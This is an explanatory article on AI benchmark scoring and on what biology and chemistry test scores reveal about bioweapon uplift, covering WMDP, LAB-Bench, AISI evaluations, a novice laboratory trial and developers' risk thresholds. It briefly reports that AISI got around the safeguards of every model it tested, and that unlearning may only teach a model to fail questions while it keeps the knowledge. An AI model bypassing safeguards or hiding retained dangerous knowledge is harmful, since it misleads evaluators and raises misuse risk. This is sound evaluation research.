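When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope of the curve, *a*, shows how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores.

In this invented example, two tests each have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Only model B has taken both tests.

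| | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | Not taken (predicted 12%) | 1.0 |
| Model B | 95% | 49% | 2.9 |
| Model C | Not taken (predicted 99%) | 80% | 4.4 |

Model B's 95% on the old test puts its ability at 2.9. It scores 49% on the new test, so that test has a difficulty of about 3.0. Model C's 80% on the new test then gives it an ability of 4.4. Models A and C are now on the same scale, even though they share no test. Distances on this scale are meaningful, but its zero point and units are arbitrary.

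The scale also shows how much a saturated test understates the differences between models. Models B and C would be only four points apart on the old test, but they are 31 points apart on the new one.

In this example, the estimates for the new test and model C depend on model B's score on the old test. Suppose model B had seen some of the old questions and would otherwise have scored 90%. Its estimated ability would then be 2.2, the new test's estimated difficulty would be about 2.3, and model C's estimated ability would fall from 4.4 to 3.6, although nobody had found anything wrong with model C's own score. Linking dozens of models and tests makes one unreliable score matter much less, but it gives less protection if many models have seen the same test.

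The basic model also assumes that one number can describe an AI model's ability. An AI model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at biology will get a middling value that misrepresents both. The curve also assumes that an able enough AI model would score 100%. If faulty questions cap a test at 92%, the missing marks will lower the ability estimate unless someone adds the cap to the formula.

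### Uses for a saturated test

Zhu and colleagues would keep saturated tests as basic sanity checks. A model that scores 95% can still drop a long way, so the test is still good for detecting when something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and its correct answers on GPQA Diamond drop from 188 to 170. If the compressed model missed 22 questions that the original got right, and got four right that the original missed, chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a thousand.

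An oddly low score can also reveal a fault in the test run. On Vals AI's list, Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 35%, while Mistral Small 3.1, a small model from March 2025, scores 44%. Vals AI's program finds each answer by looking for a set phrase, such as "answer is (C)". A model that words its answer differently, or reaches its length limit before answering, would score badly even if it could answer the questions correctly. Someone would have to read the responses to find out whether this happened.

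The test still separates small models well. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scores 63% and its successor, GPT-5.4 Nano, scores 78%, a gap of 28 questions. The test is also useful for comparing settings on models below the top. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, scores 84% with reasoning on and 65% without it.

When two models are equally accurate, evaluators can compare their speed and the length of their output. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max both score about 94%, but Gemini takes about nine seconds per question, while Qwen takes nearly four and a half minutes and generates more than three times as much text.

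A stricter scoring rule can sometimes separate models again, as it did on Humanity's First Exam when Kelly and colleagues required models to succeed on every attempt. Evaluators with a saturated test can try this before writing new questions, since they only need to ask the existing ones again.

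## What a score says about real-world risk

Correct answers to chemistry and biology questions show only that a model can answer such questions. Concluding that it could help someone cause serious harm requires several more assumptions, and most of the disagreement about these tests is over whether those assumptions hold.

### From right answers to real help

A harmless example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose a chatbot outscores professional bakers on 300 questions about bread, and someone concludes that it will help beginners who keep baking bad loaves. That conclusion depends on four assumptions.

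| Assumption | How it could fail | How evaluators could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is relevant | The questions are about yeast, but most bad loaves come from misjudged ovens | Compare the questions with an account of how people actually fail |
| The advice is usable | The answer is correct but tells a beginner to "proof to the windowpane stage" | Have beginners try to follow the answers |
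| The user can act on it | The beginner understands the advice but can't shape the dough, or can't tell when the chatbot is wrong | Watch beginners do the task |
| Knowledge was the obstacle | The oven doesn't hold its heat, or a good recipe was one web search away | Compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet |

Suppose 100 beginners have a problem with their bread: 30 lack knowledge they can't easily find elsewhere, 50 lack skill, and 20 lack equipment. If the chatbot gives the right answer 90% of the time, 80% of those answers are usable, and half of the beginners can act on them, it helps about 11 of the 100. Ten more points on the test would raise that to 12.

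Nobody knows how much of the difficulty of dangerous laboratory work is a matter of knowledge and how much is a matter of skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. The paper describes a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

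Whether the assumptions hold also depends on the user. A trained chemist can already follow technical advice, has practical lab skills and will notice some of the model's mistakes, so the second and third assumptions are much more likely to hold. But the chemist needs the model less, and may gain mainly by saving time. AISI therefore wants its tests to cover every relevant way a model could help, including speeding up work as well as supplying missing expertise.

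### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

If giving useful help requires knowing certain material, a model that doesn't know it can't give that help, no matter who the user is or what equipment they have. A low score can therefore be enough to reject the argument that the model poses a real-world risk, but a high score supports only the first step of that argument, that the model knows the material.

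Suppose that, before testing a new model, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance it would give a novice real help with a dangerous task.

| | Hard test, strong elicitation | Hard test, weak elicitation | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of helpful models that score high | 95% | 60% | 99% |
| Share of other models that score high | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| Chance of real help after a high score | 28% | 27% | 20% |
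| Chance of real help after a low score | 3% | 14% | 8% |

In the first column, a low score cuts the chance from 20% to 3%, while a high score raises it only to 28%, because many knowledgeable models would still be of little use to a novice. With weak elicitation, a low score is much less reassuring, since a model that could help a novice will often fail the test too. On the saturated test, a high score barely changes the chance. A low score would still be fairly reassuring, but it comes up less than 3% of the time.

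While models scored well below experts, safety evaluators could use question sets to clear a model quickly and spend their time on other things. Once a test is saturated and every new model outscores the experts, it can no longer clear any of them. Evaluators then have to test the later steps of the argument, which is slower and more expensive.

A low score rules out a danger only if a model would need the tested knowledge to help cause it. A model that is bad at recalling facts may do well once it has a search tool. It may also fail in one area and be useful in another. AISI saw large differences in results between areas of cyber security, and concluded that a poor result in one was not enough to judge how much a model could help in the others.

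A high score can be more informative if someone first finds out what it means in practice. In AISI's scheme, studies with human participants show what level of ability makes a difference to people, and cheaper automated tests then track whether new models reach that level. Suppose beginners baked noticeably better bread with chatbots that scored above 70% on the bread test. A score of 75% for the next chatbot would then suggest that it could help beginners too, which would be a reason for concern if the test measured a dangerous capability. The institute aims to choose a set of tests for each dangerous capability and decide in advance which results would be concerning.

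Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that even if a model outscores experts, evaluators may still need evidence that instructions as good as an expert's help people do better at a real task.

### WMDP and LAB-Bench

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is one of two public tests from 2024 that come up often in arguments about biological risk. It has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. A team led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. They wrote questions about related material, such as the background someone would need to learn first, and removed those that looked too sensitive.

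WMDP was also designed to test unlearning, extra training meant to remove one subject from a model without affecting the rest of its knowledge. If unlearning works, the model's WMDP score should fall towards the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score should hardly move.

LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about tasks in biology research, including finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, searching a database, working with a DNA sequence and finding the mistake in a protocol (the written instructions for an experiment). FutureHouse built it to test whether models could be useful to scientists. Developers have since also used it as evidence about risk, because a model that can help a legitimate researcher may also be able to help someone who intends harm.

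If these benchmarks were about baking bread, a WMDP question might ask which temperature kills yeast. A LAB-Bench question might give a recipe in which someone has changed "lukewarm" to "boiling", report that the dough never rose, and ask which of four changes would fix it. The first is a proxy for knowledge and the second for practical competence, but both can be answered without baking anything.

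Both tests have the usual weakness of multiple choice, which is that models can rule out wrong options. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that the LAB-Bench paper itself raises this problem.

A more serious objection to WMDP is that its questions deliberately test knowledge one step away from what is dangerous. A model that is good at biology in general will do well on them, so a high score can't distinguish a dangerous model from a good tutor. The best reply is that a public test has to keep this distance, and that a model which doesn't know the background is unlikely to manage the harder material. This is a fair defence of using WMDP to rule models out, but a much weaker one now that frontier models know the background well.

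A low score after unlearning may mean that the training removed the knowledge, or only that it taught the model to fail on questions of this kind. Evaluators can check by training the model a little more on related material. If the score jumps back up, the knowledge was still there.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how people interpret scores on LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, but readers often treat the scores as predictions of how much a novice would gain from using a model. A novice may not know the terms, and so may never ask the question that the model can answer. The criticism applies to this interpretation more than to LAB-Bench, whose makers had researchers in mind.

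### What AISI's private questions have shown

AISI avoided some of these problems by writing open-ended questions, keeping them private and phrasing many of them as a novice would. For its May 2024 report, it tested five public models, under code names, on more than 600 questions in basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology. The experts it compared them with could search the web and take up to an hour per question.

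Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The model called Green did slightly worse, and Yellow gave more partly correct or incomplete answers than the experts or the other models. The result for Yellow is less certain than it looks, because AISI's automated grader disagreed with human graders mainly about what counted as partly correct. Corrected for chance, the grader's agreement with people was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between people. AISI later improved the grader.

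The expert groups were also small. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each chemistry and automation question, and 11 shared the advanced biology questions.

By December 2025, models were well ahead of the experts in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses two private question sets, one for each science, with more than 280 open questions each. It gives models' scores relative to the expert baseline, which makes them easy to misread. In biology, the experts scored 38% and the best models did up to 60% better, which means they scored up to about 61%, not 98%.

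| AISI's biology questions | Experts | Models relative to experts | Implied score for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set, 2022 | 38% | 40% lower | About 23% |
| Whole set, 2025 | 38% | Up to 60% higher | About 61% |
| Troubleshooting questions, 2025 | 44% | Almost 90% higher | About 83% |

In chemistry, where experts scored 48%, models were catching up quickly. They had also improved at giving advice on laboratory problems from photographs. Until mid-2025, their advice was far worse than a PhD student's, but after that some models beat the experts for the first time.

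These results and those from May 2024 don't form a single series, because AISI had regrouped its questions. The "PhD-level" expert baseline also includes professionals without PhDs whom AISI considered equivalent, such as those with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Someone who works in policy may know very little about why a cell culture has died, so the lead over working laboratory scientists may be smaller than the lead in the table.

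AISI has also studied whether models help people with a task that is closer to real-world harm than answering questions. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical effect depends on how many people succeed without a model. For example, 4.7 times the odds would raise a 20% success rate to 54%, and a 5% success rate to 20%.

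This is direct evidence that a model can help a novice produce better instructions. AISI also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weaker evidence, because people who try harder may both ask more questions and do better in the laboratory.

A real user would also have to get past the model's safeguards. AISI found ways around them in every system it had tested at the time, and the answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

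### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public test of the last two assumptions is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

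The researchers had chosen these models for their high scores on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. One of them, o3, had outscored 94% of the virologists on that test. The models also ran without the safety filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than usual.

The main outcome, which the team registered before the trial, was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it, as did five of the 76 without them.

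| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all five | | | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is compatible with models making success four times less likely or two and a half times more likely. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. Its best estimate was 42% more successes on a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. But the interval runs from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. A doubling is well within that range, but a fivefold improvement looks unlikely.

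The trial had a poor chance of detecting even a large effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a significant difference. The result therefore does not prove that language models don't help novices.

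The models also seemed to help people make partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. People with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. With more time, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks, though the trial can't show how much.

The participants' records suggest why the models' knowledge did not turn into practical help. For the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that an expert might have caught. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although AISI's tests suggest that models were becoming good at giving advice from pictures. Both groups rated YouTube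 as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching someone else.

Heavier use of a model predicted success in AISI's studies but not in the cell culture task. The tasks and participants differed, so these findings don't necessarily conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that people who talk more with a model get more help from it.

In the trial, models that beat most experts on written questions did not produce the large gain among novices that many people had expected. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed by Hong and colleagues had predicted that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. Anyone who had relied on the Virology Capabilities Test alone would probably have made a similar mistake. The trial can't show that higher scores never lead to more help, because it compared people with and without models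 rather than weaker models with stronger ones.

The trial is also limited to mid-2025 models. GPT-5 reached participants only in the last few weeks, and developers have released several generations since. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a "snapshot" to compare with later trials. The paper also warns against treating the result as a worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and more practised users might get more out of them. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real novice would have to find.

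### How developers weigh question scores

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes using question sets to supplement trials with human participants, expert red-teaming and longer virology tasks. The question sets were LAB-Bench and a set of knowledge questions about biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help its stricter ASL-3 safeguards were meant to prevent, so it released the model with those safeguards.

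OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework builds in a margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical level of capability. All three approaches suit evidence like question scores, because they let a developer act on a danger that tests have failed to rule out, without waiting for proof.

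Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis than before on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card. The company now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, as defined in the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could do the work of rare experts, which matters most for new kinds of weapon.

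Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Another high score on a knowledge test would not change that decision, so the remaining question is whether the model reaches the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic judged that it did not, because it shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

Question sets are badly suited to testing for CB-2. Each question needs an answer that experts already know, but the concern is that a model could help produce something new. MCNAIR, which externally reviewed Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1, says that judgment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was a design task from May 2026.

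Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

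This study is much closer to the real concern than a question set, but it shares some of the same problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Such impressions can be unreliable. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without language models became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it helped. The expert teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model. If that trouble lowered the feasibility scores, they are weaker evidence that the model itself falls short, just as a low test score is weaker evidence when elicitation was poor.

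The conclusion also depends on where the developer sets its risk threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among its policy changes. According to The Next Web, the report accepts that the company's models may give such groups significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old threshold on the same evidence.

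Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have led to the opposite decision. If that result were a feasibility score of 5 out of 10, for example, outsiders could argue about whether 5 is too high and see when a model reaches it.
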